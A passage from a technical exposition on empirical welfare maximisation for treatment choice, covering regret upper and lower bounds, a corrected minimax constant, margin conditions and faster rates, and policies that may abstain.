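Dekel and Kapila state a bound of the same form for classification. The added term does not depend on the policy class and is small. For $\delta = 0.05$, it is $2.45/\sqrt n$ inside the brackets, while the first term is $174/\sqrt n$ when $v = 5$ and $C_1 = 78$.

The factor 2 can go here as well. Apply McDiarmid's inequality to

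$$\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big\{\big[\widehat W(\pi)-W(\pi)\big]-\big[\widehat W(\pi^*)-W(\pi^*)\big]\Big\},$$

which is at least as large as the regret in every sample. Its mean equals that of the one-sided error, since the second bracket averages to zero. Replacing one person still changes it by at most $M/(\kappa n)$, because $f_\pi$ and $f_{\pi^*}$ differ by at most one weighted outcome. Both terms of the bound are then half as large. For 1,000 people, $v = 5$ and a fair coin, the short proof bounds expected regret by $0.50M$, and in at least 95% of samples regret is at most $0.58M$.

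This partly answers Opocher's complaint about average regret. The guarantee now covers nearly all the samples that might have been drawn. But it still doesn't depend on the actual sample, so a planner whose data are unusually clear gets the same bound as one whose data are messy.

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes. Aistleitner (2015), in *Fully explicit large deviation inequalities for empirical processes*, uses an inequality of Massart's that bounds deviations mainly in terms of the variance, so the bound can be much smaller when the variance is low. The paper aimed to give every constant a value, for use in numerical integration, but the constants are large. For functions bounded by 1, the general bound on a sum of $n$ terms includes $58{,}000\,v$. Since the sum cannot exceed $n$, the inequality gives no information with fewer than 58,000 observations per unit of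 VC dimension.

### Countable classes

Kitagawa and Tetenov add one technical condition, that $\Pi$ is countable. The proof needs this condition because it takes expectations of a supremum over $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ is uncountable, the supremum may not be measurable, which would leave its expectation undefined. Their own examples violate the condition, because a cut-off or a coefficient can be any real number, but they note that any computer search covers only countably many policies in practice.

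Ordinary classes satisfy the condition. One example is the class of rules "treat if $x$ is at least $c$". Let $c_1, c_2, \dots$ be rational numbers that increase towards $c$. Someone with $x \ge c$ passes every cut-off $c_n$, and someone with $x < c$ eventually fails them. The rules with cut-offs $c_n$ therefore converge to the rule with cut-off $c$ at every $x$, and their estimated and true welfare converge to that rule's estimated and true welfare. So the supremum over rational cut-offs equals the supremum over all cut-offs. Aistleitner makes the same point about boxes with rational corners, and linear scores with rational coefficients also work if the intercepts approach their limit from slightly above.

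Delatte calls a random process separable if a countable subset controls it in this way, and gives an example of one that is not. The class of all rules that treat exactly one value of a continuous covariate has the same defect, even though its VC dimension is 1. Any countable subset of these rules will almost surely treat no one in the sample, while the full class can treat whichever person has the highest score. Baraud avoids the problem by defining the expected supremum over an uncountable class as the largest expected supremum over any of its countable subclasses.

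In either case, $\hat\pi$ exists. On a given sample, $\widehat W$ takes only finitely many values, so some policy attains the largest.

### Why the bound holds in every population

In the proof, unconfoundedness and overlap make $W(\pi)$ the mean of $f_\pi$. Bounded outcomes and overlap limit the size of $f_\pi$. Random sampling justifies exchanging $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$. Because the propensity score is known, the functions $f_\pi$ do not depend on the data.

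The proof uses no other property of the population. The Sauer–Shelah lemma and Haussler's bound hold for any set of points, so the covariates can have any distribution. The proof never estimates $\tau(x)$, so the treatment effect need not vary smoothly with $x$. Once the data are fixed, the bound on the random signs depends only on $n$, $v$, $M$ and $\kappa$, so averaging over data sets leaves it unchanged, whatever population they come from.

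Kitagawa and Tetenov explain that regret in a fixed population may shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but how much faster depends on features of the population that the planner does not know. A rate that holds separately in each population therefore gives no guarantee at any particular sample size, which is why they want a uniform bound. That bound has to cover the worst population, so it can be far too loose for an easy one. Athey and Wager point out that Theorem 2.1 also holds at every $n$, whereas their own regret bounds cover observational data with unknown propensity scores but are asymptotic in $n$. Because the theorem holds at every $n$, the policy class can grow with the sample. If $v$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/2}$, worst-case regret still falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$.

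The argument also extends to a target population whose covariates are distributed differently from those of the sampled population, provided the treatment effect at each $x$ is the same in both. For example, a city might plan a programme using an experiment from a younger city. Let $\rho(x)$ be the covariate density in the target population divided by that in the sampled one. Kitagawa and Tetenov multiply each person's score by $\rho(X_i)$ and maximise as before. If $\rho$ is known and never exceeds $\bar\rho$, the weights are fixed functions of the data, so the class is no more complex than before and only the envelope grows. The same proof then bounds regret in the target population by $\bar\rho\,C_1(M/\kappa)\sqrt{v/n}$. If the share of sixty-year-olds is three times as large in the target population, and no other age group is more over-represented, the bound triples.

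## Why no method can beat the rate in the worst case

The upper bound leaves open whether a cleverer method could do better, for instance with regret that shrinks like $1/n$ in every population. Theorem 2.2 of Kitagawa and Tetenov rules this out. For any rule that turns a sample into a policy, and any $n \ge 16v$,

$$\sup_{P}\Big\{W^*_\Pi - E_P\big[W(\hat\pi)\big]\Big\} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,e^{-2\sqrt2}\,M\sqrt{\frac vn} \;\approx\; 0.03\,M\sqrt{\frac vn}.$$

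The supremum is over the same populations as in Theorem 2.1, but $\hat\pi$ need not come from EWM. The proof constructs a family of populations that no method can reliably tell apart with $n$ observations.

### A family of hard populations

Since $\Pi$ has VC dimension $v$, it shatters some set of $v$ points. Suppose that the population is divided equally among these points and that a fair coin decided who was treated in the data. We measure outcomes in units of $M$, so they lie between −1/2 and 1/2. Untreated people always have the outcome 0, and treated people have the outcome 1/2 or −1/2. At each point, the probability that a treated person has the outcome 1/2 is either $\frac12+\gamma$, which makes the average effect $\gamma$, or $\frac12-\gamma$, which makes it $-\gamma$. Choosing between these separately at each point gives $2^v$ possible populations.

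The best policy treats exactly the points with positive effects, and it belongs to $\Pi$ because $\Pi$ shatters the points. A learned policy loses $\gamma$ for every person at a point whose sign it gets wrong, so choosing a policy amounts to guessing $v$ signs.

Now let fair coins pick the signs. A rule's worst regret over the $2^v$ populations is at least its average regret over them, which is $\gamma$ times the average chance of a wrong guess. The best guess at each point follows the majority of the treated people there. Let $s$ be the number of good outcomes among them minus the number of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the best guess is wrong, given the data, is

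$$\frac{1}{1+a^{|s|}}, \qquad a = \frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}.$$

The proof can use any $\gamma$, so it should use the one that hurts most. With $v = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, there are about 100 treated people at each point, and a normal approximation gives these figures:

| Effect $\gamma$, as a share of the outcome range | Chance of guessing the sign wrong | Regret, as a share of the outcome range |
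|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 0.4% |
| 3.5% | 24% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | under 0.01% | under 0.002% |

Regret is greatest when the effect is of intermediate size, because tiny effects, though nearly impossible to detect, add little regret when missed, and large ones are easy to detect. The standard error of the average treated outcome at one point is about $\sqrt{v/(2n)}$, or 5% here, and the worst effect is about three quarters of that, or 3.8%. Both the effect and the regret it causes are therefore of order $\sqrt{v/n}$. *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, which also has a lower bound that reflects the variance in the data, makes the related point that if effects shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, learning a policy better than a random one is effectively impossible, but every policy then has regret below that order.

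### Checking the constant

Since $a > 1$, the chance of a wrong guess is at least $\frac12a^{-|s|}$. By Jensen's inequality, its average is at least $\frac12a^{-E|s|}$, so the proof needs an upper bound on $E|s|$. Kitagawa and Tetenov's supplement uses $\sqrt{n/(8v)}$ as this bound and sets $\gamma = \sqrt{v/n}$.

That bound on $E|s|$ is too small, for two reasons. The supplement takes the mean absolute value of a sum of $k$ random signs to be at most $\sqrt{k/4}$. This is right for the number of plus signs minus $k/2$, but the sum is twice that, so the bound should be $\sqrt k$. The supplement also treats the signs at one point as independent. They are independent given the effect, but here a coin flip determines the effect, which biases all the signs at a point in the same direction.

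Both slips can be repaired. With $k$ treated people at a point, each sign has mean $2\gamma$ or each has mean $-2\gamma$, so $E[s^2] = k + 4\gamma^2k(k-1)$. The number $k$ is binomial with mean $n/(2v)$, and averaging over it gives

$$E[s^2] \;\le\; \frac{n}{2v} + \frac{\gamma^2n^2}{v^2}.$$

Now choose $\gamma = \frac12\sqrt{v/n}$ instead. The right side becomes $3n/(4v)$, so $E|s| \le \sqrt{3n/(4v)}$. For $n \ge 16v$, this makes $a^{E|s|}$ at most $e^{1.77}$, and the average regret is at least

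$$\gamma\cdot\tfrac12e^{-1.77} \;\ge\; 0.042\sqrt{\frac vn}.$$

This is above 0.03, so Theorem 2.2 holds as stated. The smaller $\gamma$ matters because with the original choice the repaired steps give a constant below 0.005. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, report a similar mistake in the constant of a textbook's lower bound for classification, which also leaves the rate unchanged.

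### A sharper constant from classification

The normal approximation used for the table gives about 0.12 for this family at its worst $\gamma$, so the inequalities in the proof are quite loose. This family is also easier than some others because its untreated outcomes are always zero, so there is only one average to learn at each point.

Suppose instead that all outcomes are 1/2 or −1/2, with averages of $\gamma/2$ for the treated and $-\gamma/2$ for the untreated at some points, and the reverse at the others. The effects are still $\pm\gamma$. If we flip the sign of every untreated outcome, each person's outcome becomes a noisy label for whether to treat at their point, and the label is correct with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$. This is classification with noisy labels, so lower bounds for that problem apply unchanged.

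Translated to treatment choice, Kontorovich and Pinelis's exact solution implies that no method can have worst-case regret below $c\,M\sqrt{v/n}$, where $c$ tends to 0.16997 as $n/v$ grows. This limit is the maximum of $z\,\Phi(-z)$, reached at $z \approx 0.75$. Here $z$ is the size of an effect in standard errors, and $\Phi(-z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-z$, is the chance of getting the effect's sign wrong. They also prove that $c = 1/8$ is valid for every $n \ge 3v/41$, which removes the need for $n \ge 16v$.

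For 1,000 people, $v = 5$ and a fair coin, the lower bound is about $0.012M$. The short proof's upper bound for EWM was $0.50M$, about 40 times as large. The smallest worst-case regret that any method can achieve lies between the two. In an earnings study with a range of \$50,000, that means between \$600 and \$25,000 per person, so a planner can know that the rates match and still have very little idea of the actual loss.

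### Which methods and populations the theorem covers

The theorem also applies to rules that can choose policies outside $\Pi$, such as plug-in rules based on a flexible regression. In the hard populations, $\Pi$ contains the first-best policy, so no policy outside $\Pi$ can do better. In other populations, such a rule can beat every policy in $\Pi$, but no rule does so in all populations. For the same reason, knowing in advance that $\Pi$ contains the first-best policy does not improve the worst-case rate. Both the upper and the lower bound still hold when the supremum is restricted to populations where $\Pi$ contains that policy.

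The worst population changes with $n$. If the effects stay fixed at 10% of the outcome range and there are five points, the chance of a wrong sign at each point is about 2% with 1,000 people and less than one in a billion with 10,000. So in any one hard population, regret soon falls much faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem is only that at each sample size there is some population, with effects just small enough to be missed, where regret is still of order $\sqrt{v/n}$. Faster rates are possible if a margin condition limits how many people have effects close to zero.

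If $v$ grows in proportion to $n$, the lower bound does not shrink. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) has a similar result for a planner who must decide on many separate programmes with one noisy estimate for each. No rule makes worst-case regret vanish unless the estimates become more precise, however many programmes there are. The minimax rule is to adopt every programme whose estimate is positive.

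Opocher mentions a common objection to the minimax approach, that the populations which attain the worst case are often degenerate and implausible. This objection seems only partly to apply here. Few real populations have just $v$ kinds of people with unrelated effects of identical size. But these cases are hard because the effects are about as large as their standard errors, which is common in social programmes.

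### The gap in the overlap constant

The upper and lower bounds depend on $v$, $n$ and $M$ in the same way, but only the upper bound depends on $\kappa$, growing in proportion to $1/\kappa$. The lower bound does not contain $\kappa$ because every hard population assigns treatment by a fair coin. At $\kappa = 0.05$, this difference contributes a factor of 20 to the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound.

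A small change to the construction gives a lower bound that does depend on $\kappa$. Go back to the first family, but let only a share $\kappa$ of people be treated in the data. Each point then has about $\kappa n/v$ treated people instead of $n/(2v)$, and the untreated still reveal nothing about the effect. With $\gamma = \frac12\sqrt{v/(2\kappa n)}$, the repaired proof goes through as before and gives

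$$\sup_{P}\Big\{W^*_\Pi - E_P\big[W(\hat\pi)\big]\Big\} \;\ge\; 0.03\,M\sqrt{\frac{v}{\kappa n}} \qquad\text{for } n \ge \frac{8v}{\kappa}.$$

The sharper upper bound derived earlier replaces the factor $1/\kappa$ with $1/\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)}$, which is at most $\sqrt{2/\kappa}$. Together with the lower bound, this shows that worst-case regret is of order $M\sqrt{v/(\kappa n)}$ once $n \ge 8v/\kappa$, and that EWM attains this order. The gap between the published theorems comes from their proofs, not from a weakness of the method.

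### Rate-optimal is weaker than optimal

A method is minimax rate-optimal if its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the smallest worst-case regret any method can achieve. EWM has this property, but so do many other methods. An analyst who throws away 99% of the sample and runs EWM on the rest has a regret bound ten times as large, which is still of order $\sqrt{v/n}$.

More sensible alternatives also attain the rate. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* shows this for a family of Bayesian rules, with EWM as the limiting case in which the prior has no weight. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove it for a version of EWM that subtracts the sample mean from outcomes. In their simulations, this version was never much worse than ordinary EWM, and it was much better when average outcomes were far from zero. The theory gives no reason to prefer either version, so the choice between them has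 to rest on the simulations.

An exactly minimax rule has the lowest possible worst-case regret, constant included. Kitagawa and Tetenov do not derive one for general policy classes, but Stoye did for the choice between treating everyone and treating no one, with outcomes of 0 or 1. As Opocher presents the rule, the planner treats everyone if

$$N_1\big(\bar Y_1-\tfrac12\big) > N_0\big(\bar Y_0-\tfrac12\big),$$

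treats no one if the inequality is reversed, and flips a coin if the two sides are equal. Here $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of treated and untreated people in the sample, and $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_0$ are their average outcomes. If a fair coin assigned treatment and outcomes are recoded as −1/2 and 1/2, the left side minus the right is half the sum of the EWM scores. EWM is therefore exactly minimax in this case, provided that it uses this coding and breaks ties by a coin flip. With outcomes left as 0 and 1, it compares the number of successes in the two groups, and it can choose differently when the groups are unequal in size.

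For classification with every subset of $v$ points allowed, Kontorovich and Pinelis also found that every method that minimises the number of errors in the sample is minimax to leading order as $n/v$ grows. These methods differ from the exact optimum only in how they handle ties. Kontorovich and Pinelis consider an exact calculation of the largest constant over all classes of a given VC dimension "beyond the reach of current methods".

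Methods with the same worst-case rate can still differ on easier populations. In classification, the optimal bound shrinks with the error rate of the best rule in the class. The known guarantee for minimising sample error has extra logarithmic factors when that error rate is small. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed these factors with a method that can predict with rules outside the class. Their bound has a constant of 200 million, so it is not yet useful as a numerical guarantee. The improvement would also seldom matter for treatment choice, where the labels are very noisy unless treatment almost determines the outcome.

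Rate optimality does not make a rule admissible either. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule never has higher regret and sometimes has lower. Opocher reports an example from poverty targeting, where a planner divides a fixed budget among households and treats noisy estimates of their poverty as exact. Yamin (2026) showed that this rule is inadmissible. The result does not cover EWM, but it shows that treating estimates as exact in a welfare problem can lead to avoidable regret. Closer to EWM, Ishihara and Kurisu (2025) studied rules that pull each covariate cell's estimated effect towards the overall average. If effects vary between cells by a limited amount, these rules can have lower worst-case regret than both separate decisions for each cell and one decision for everyone. However, they need an assumption about how much effects vary, and EWM does not.

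These results depend on measuring performance by average regret. For a single yes-or-no decision in large samples, treating everyone if the estimated effect is positive and no one if it is negative is optimal by that standard, whether the planner minimises worst-case regret or averages regret over a prior. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) shows that the two approaches lead to different rules if performance is measured by average squared regret, which penalises occasional large losses more heavily. The minimax rule then treats only a fraction of the population unless the evidence is overwhelming. By the formula in Opocher's review, it treats about 92% of people when the estimated effect is one standard error above zero.

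## When regret falls faster than one over root n

The lower bound of order $\sqrt{v/n}$ comes from populations in which every effect is slightly too small to detect reliably. If few people have effects that small, regret can fall faster. Kitagawa and Tetenov capture this with a margin condition, which limits how many people have effects close to zero. It requires constants $\alpha > 0$ and $\eta$ between 0 and $M$ such that

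$$P\big(|\tau(X)| \le t\big) \;\le\; \left(\frac t\eta\right)^{\alpha} \qquad\text{for all } 0 \le t \le \eta.$$

A larger $\alpha$ or $\eta$ means fewer people near zero. The condition comes from work on classification by Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov.

Kitagawa and Tetenov give three examples. In the first, $\tau(X)$ has a density that never exceeds $p$, so at most a share $2pt$ of people have effects within $t$ of zero, which gives $\alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 1/(2p)$. In the second, $X$ is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2 and $\tau(x) = -x^3$. This curve is flat near zero, so many people have effects close to zero. The share within $t$ of zero is $2t^{1/3}$, which gives $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\eta = 1/8$. In the third, $\tau(x)$ is $x-h$ for $x \le 0$ and $x+h$ for $x > 0$, which leaves a gap in effects between $-h$ and $h$. Almost nobody has an effect within $h$ of zero, so the condition holds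 with $\eta = h$ and any $\alpha$.

We can infer little about $\alpha$ from the range of the effects. Effects spread evenly between −1/8 and 1/8 have the same range as the cubic curve, but 0.8% of people have effects within 0.001 of zero, compared with 20% under the cubic curve.

### The faster rate

Theorem 2.3 adds two assumptions to the usual three: the margin condition, and that $\Pi$ contains the first-best policy. Worst-case regret is then at most

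$$c\left(\frac vn\right)^{\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}}$$

at every $n$, where $c$ depends only on $M$, $\kappa$, $\eta$ and $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Exponent of $v/n$ | Sample growth needed to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1/2 | 100 times |
| 1/3 | 4/7 | 56 times |
| 1 | 2/3 | 32 times |
| very large | near 1 | 10 times |

Theorem 2.4 gives a lower bound with the same exponent. If $v \ge 2$ and $n \ge \max\{(M/\eta)^2,\,4^{2+\alpha}\}(v-1)$, the worst-case regret of any rule is at least

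$$\tfrac12e^{-2\sqrt2}\,M^{\frac{2(1+\alpha)}{2+\alpha}}\,\eta^{-\frac{\alpha}{2+\alpha}}\left(\frac{v-1}{n}\right)^{\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}}.$$

The construction puts most people at one point where treatment clearly helps, and spreads the rest over $v-1$ points with effects of $\pm\gamma$. Under the margin condition, those points can hold a combined share of at most $(\gamma/\eta)^\alpha$. Leaving out constants, each has about $n\gamma^\alpha/v$ people in the sample, so the standard error there is about $\sqrt{v/(n\gamma^\alpha)}$. Regret is largest when $\gamma$ is about as large as this standard error, which makes $\gamma^{2+\alpha}$ of order $v/n$. Missing such effects lowers the average outcome by $\gamma$ among a share $\gamma^\alpha$ of people, so total regret is of order $\gamma^{1+\alpha}$, which is the rate in the theorem.

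The proof reuses the faulty bound on $E|s|$ from Theorem 2.2. The same repair works if $\gamma^{2+\alpha} = \frac14\eta^\alpha(v-1)/n$, with outcomes measured in units of $M$. It lowers the constant from 0.03 to 0.018 and does not change the rate.

### From small regret to small noise

A threshold rule shows where the improvement comes from. Let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the treatment effect be $x - 1/2$, so that the best cut-off is 1/2 and $\alpha = 1$. A cut-off that is off by $s$ assigns the wrong treatment to a share $s$ of people, whose effects average $s/2$ in size, so its regret is $s^2/2$. The two cut-offs differ only in how they treat the people between them, so the noise in comparing them is of order $\sqrt{s/n}$. EWM is likely to choose the wrong cut-off only if this noise is as large as the regret. That requires $s$ to be at most of order $n^{-1/3}$, so regret is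 at most of order $n^{-2/3}$. The proof of Theorem 2.1 instead used a noise bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ for every policy, however little it differed from the best one.

For a general class, the first step is to show that a policy with low regret disagrees with the first-best policy about few people. Let $\Delta$ be the share on whom they disagree. At most $(t/\eta)^\alpha$ of the population have effects of size $t$ or less, so the policy mistreats at least a share $\Delta-(t/\eta)^\alpha$ who lose more than $t$ each. Regret is therefore at least $t\,[\Delta-(t/\eta)^\alpha]$. Choosing the $t$ that makes this largest and solving for $\Delta$ gives

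$$\Delta \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\left(\frac{\text{regret}}{\alpha\,\eta}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}}.$$

With $\eta = M/2$, a policy whose regret is 0.1% of the outcome range can differ from the first-best policy for at most 9% of people if $\alpha = 1$, but for up to 37% if $\alpha = 1/3$.

The two policies' scores are equal for everyone they treat alike, so the variance of the difference in scores is at most a constant times $\Delta$. The proof therefore needs a maximal inequality, which bounds the expected largest error over a class of functions, and this bound must shrink with the variance. Kitagawa and Tetenov use symmetrisation and chaining to derive a bound of order $\delta\sqrt{v/n}$ for functions with root mean square at most $\delta$.

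A single bound for all of $\Pi$ would waste this gain, because policies far from the best one have large variances. Kitagawa and Tetenov cut the class into slices by regret, with each slice reaching a fixed multiple further than the last, and apply the inequality to each. In a slice with regret about $r$, the variance is at most of order $r^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. EWM is likely to land there only if

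$$r \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac vn}\;r^{\frac{\alpha}{2(1+\alpha)}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r \;\lesssim\; \left(\frac vn\right)^{\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}},$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". Statisticians call this kind of argument localisation.

So far the argument has used only the average error in each slice, and some samples have larger errors. McDiarmid's inequality would allow for deviations of order $1/\sqrt n$ in every slice, which would undo the improvement. Michel Talagrand found inequalities in which the deviation depends on the variance, and Kitagawa and Tetenov use a version by Olivier Bousquet. Let $S$ be the largest amount by which a sample average exceeds its mean, over functions with absolute value at most $\bar F$ and mean square at most $\delta^2$. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

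$$S \;\le\; E[S] + \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\delta^2+4\bar F\,E[S])\,t}{n}} + \frac{2\bar Ft}{3n}.$$

If $\delta$ is small, so is the square root, and the last term is of order $1/n$. The chance that regret exceeds a large multiple of the rate then falls exponentially in that multiple, which is enough to bound average regret.

### A missing logarithm

The maximal inequality in the supplement is not quite right. Its proof applies the covering bound for radius $\varepsilon\bar F$ at the smaller radius $\varepsilon\delta$. Suppose a population consists of $N$ equal groups and each policy treats exactly one of them, so $v = 1$. The indicator functions of the groups have $\delta = 1/\sqrt N$. In large samples, the most over-represented group's share of the sample exceeds its share of the population by about $\sqrt{2\ln N/(nN)}$. For large enough $N$, this is more than any fixed multiple of $\delta\sqrt{v/n}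 = \sqrt{1/(nN)}$.

Sawarni and colleagues prove an inequality of the same kind with $v\ln(n/v)$ in place of $v$. Using it in the argument above gives Theorem 2.3 with $(v/n)\ln(n/v)$ in place of $v/n$. The exponent is unchanged, but the upper and lower bounds then match only up to a logarithmic factor.

Some classes do need the logarithm when there is a gap. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, studied classification in which the probabilities of the two labels differ by at least $h$ at every $x$. If $h > \sqrt{v/n}$ and the class contains the best classifier, regret is at most of order

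$$\frac{v}{nh}\left(1+\ln\frac{nh^2}{v}\right).$$

For linear rules in two or more covariates, provably no method can avoid the logarithm. The logarithm disappears for a single cut-off on one covariate. There, a gap of $h$ confines the likely errors to about $1/h^2$ people next to the true cut-off, so regret is of order $1/(nh)$. *Localization of VC Classes* (2016) calls VC dimension the right complexity measure when nothing restricts the population. When there is a gap, VC dimension alone does not determine the rate.

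### Why both extra assumptions matter

A gap does not help if $\Pi$ lacks the first-best policy. Suppose $\Pi$ contains only "treat only people under 40" and "treat only people aged 40 or over", each covering half the population, and treatment raises everyone's outcome by at least 10% of the range. If the two groups' average effects differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, EWM picks the worse policy in a sizeable share of samples, and regret is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The two policies have almost the same welfare but assign everyone opposite treatments, so low regret no longer implies little noise in the comparison between them.

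The margin condition also rules out any group with an effect of exactly zero. Giving these people the wrong treatment does not reduce welfare, but their outcomes still add noise. Suppose there are 10,000 people and $\Pi$ contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one". Treatment raises the outcome of 1% of people by $M$, the largest possible effect, and does nothing for the rest, whose outcomes are $\pm M/2$ at random. If a fair coin assigns treatment, the scores of the 1% add up to about $100M$, while the total for the others is random with a standard deviation of about $100M$. EWM therefore treats no one in about 16% of samples. If the share who benefit is $1/\sqrt n$ at other sample sizes, regret stays near $0.16M/\sqrt n$, even though $\Pi$ contains the first-best policy and every nonzero effect is as large as possible.

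### One fixed population

Luedtke and Chambaz (2017), in *Faster Rates for Policy Learning*, dropped both assumptions and still found that regret vanishes faster than $1/\sqrt n$ when the population is held fixed as the sample grows. Their result requires only that the policy class is Donsker. A class is Donsker if the errors in its policies' estimated welfare, scaled by $\sqrt n$ and viewed together as one random function on the class, converge in distribution to a Gaussian process with continuous paths. Continuity means that two policies that agree about almost everyone have almost the same scaled error.

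Under technical measurability conditions, every class of finite VC dimension is Donsker in every population. Some classes of infinite VC dimension are also Donsker in particular populations. For example, the class of convex regions in the plane is Donsker if the covariates have a bounded density on a bounded area.

Regret is at most the error for $\hat\pi$ minus the error for a best policy. Regret tends to zero, so in large samples $\hat\pi$ agrees with some best policy about almost everyone. By continuity, the errors for these two policies are almost equal even after multiplication by $\sqrt n$, so $\sqrt n$ times regret tends to zero. The proof allows for several best policies because it compares $\hat\pi$ with the closest one. In the example with two age groups, a large enough sample reveals any fixed difference in welfare, and if there is an exact tie, either choice has zero regret.

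The worst-case lower bound still holds because the worst-case population can change with $n$. Suppose a fair coin assigned treatment, outcomes are $\pm M/2$, and the policy must treat either everyone or no one. If the average effect is $\gamma$, regret is about $\gamma\,\Phi(-\gamma\sqrt n/M)$. All entries in the table except $n$ are percentages of the outcome range.

| $n$ | Regret if the effect is 1% | Worst effect at this $n$ | Regret at the worst effect |
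|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.75% | 0.17% |
| 1,000,000 | effectively zero | 0.075% | 0.017% |

The second column shows the kind of decline that Luedtke and Chambaz describe, and the last column falls exactly like $1/\sqrt n$. Luedtke and Chambaz note that the minimax rate stays at $1/\sqrt n$ without a margin condition, and that their method gives no explicit faster rate.

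*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) classifies how fast regret falls in a fixed population when a classifier minimises sample error. For a finite class with at least three members, regret falls exponentially. For an infinite class of finite VC dimension, it falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but for any rate faster than $1/\sqrt n$, however slightly, some population has regret at least that large at infinitely many sample sizes. With infinite VC dimension, regret can fall arbitrarily slowly. These lower bounds also apply to treatment choice, because EWM minimises sample error when a fair coin assigns treatment and outcomes are $\pm M/2$. Even the exponential rate has constants that depend on the population, so these results do not bound regret at a known $n$.

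A margin condition can help plug-in rules even more than it helps EWM. Luedtke and Chambaz show that if the estimate of $\tau(x)$ is off by at most a small amount $u$ at every $x$, the plug-in rule's regret is at most of order $u^{1+\alpha}$. Their margin condition counts only nonzero effects. A correct parametric model can have $u$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, so for $\alpha = 1$ regret is of order $1/n$, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ for EWM in the threshold example. This faster rate is consistent with Theorem 2.4 because the model adds information about $\tau$ that the theorem does not assume.

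### Policies that may abstain

Sawarni and colleagues get a rate close to $1/n$ by changing the decision problem so that a policy can treat, not treat, or abstain. Abstaining yields the average of the person's two potential outcomes plus a bonus $p$, as if the case went to a caseworker who does slightly better than a coin flip. They measure regret against the best policy in $\Pi$, which never abstains and so gets no bonus.

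The method splits the sample in two. On the first half it runs EWM to get $\hat\pi$ and keeps every policy whose estimated welfare is close to that of $\hat\pi$. It then changes each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with $\hat\pi$. On the second half it picks the changed policy with the highest estimated welfare, bonus included. With outcomes between 0 and 1, regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

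$$\frac{v\ln(n/v)+\ln(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2}.$$

This requires neither a margin condition nor a first-best policy in $\Pi$. To see why, let $D$ be the largest share of people on whom two of the retained policies disagree, and let $r_n^2 = [v\ln(n/v)+\ln(1/\delta)]/n$. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, each retained policy has regret of at most $r_n\sqrt D/\kappa$, by the variance-scaled inequality. One of them disagrees with $\hat\pi$ about at least half of $D$. Abstaining on those people gives the average welfare of the two policies plus at least $pD/2$. Regret is therefore at most about

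$$\frac{r_n\sqrt D}{\kappa}-\frac{pD}{2} \;\le\; \frac{r_n^2}{2p\kappa^2}$$

for every possible $D$. If the retained policies mostly agree, there is little noise, and if they disagree widely, the bonus makes up for it.

The transfer lemma uses VC-subgraph dimension. On the second half of the data $\hat\pi$ is fixed, so the welfare function of each changed policy equals one fixed function of the data where the policy agrees with $\hat\pi$ and another where it abstains. The sets on which policies in $\Pi$ agree with a fixed $\hat\pi$ have VC dimension $v$, so the welfare functions have subgraph dimension at most $v$, even with abstention as a third option.

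Ignoring constants and the term in $\delta$, the new bound is smaller than the usual $r_n/\kappa$ only if the bonus $p$ exceeds $r_n/\kappa$. For $v = 5$ and treatment assigned by a fair coin, this threshold is 33% of the outcome range with 1,000 people and 4% with 100,000.

Sawarni and colleagues also apply the method when the population has a gap $h$ but $\Pi$ does not contain the first-best policy. They set $p = h/2$ and decide the abstained cases separately, choosing the best treatment for each covariate value. Regret is again of order $1/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, if any two policies in $\Pi$ disagree at only a limited number of covariate values. This condition rules out cut-offs on a continuous covariate. The final policy can also lie outside $\Pi$, so a planner who is legally required to choose from $\Pi$ may not be able to use it.

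### How far an analyst could check the conditions

The Donsker condition is the easiest to check, since a finite VC dimension is enough to satisfy it and VC dimension depends only on the policy class. But it leads to a result with no rate.

It is much harder to establish whether $\Pi$ contains the first-best policy. Kitagawa and Tetenov consider this assumption plausible if the planner has well-founded beliefs about the shape of the region where treatment helps, but restrictive if outside constraints fix $\Pi$, and those constraints were a main reason for limiting $\Pi$. Data can provide evidence against the assumption, for example if a richer class achieves clearly higher welfare on new data, but failing to find such a class does not confirm it.

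The margin condition is hard to check from data because it concerns small treatment effects, which have the largest estimation error relative to their size. With $\alpha = 1$, $\eta = M/4$, $v = 5$ and 1,000 people, the effects that determine the rate are around 11% of the outcome range, about the size of their standard errors. An analyst could still defend $\alpha = 1$ by arguing that effects vary smoothly with a continuous covariate and have a nonzero slope where they cross zero. That argument fails if treatment has no effect on some group, which is a common hypothesis in programme evaluation.

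If the covariates take finitely many values and no effect is exactly zero, there is a gap equal to the size of the smallest effect, and the condition holds for every $\alpha$. But the gap may be too small to help. By the bounds of Massart and Nédélec, it improves the worst-case rate only if it exceeds about $\sqrt{v/n}$, or 7% of the outcome range for $v = 5$ and 1,000 people.

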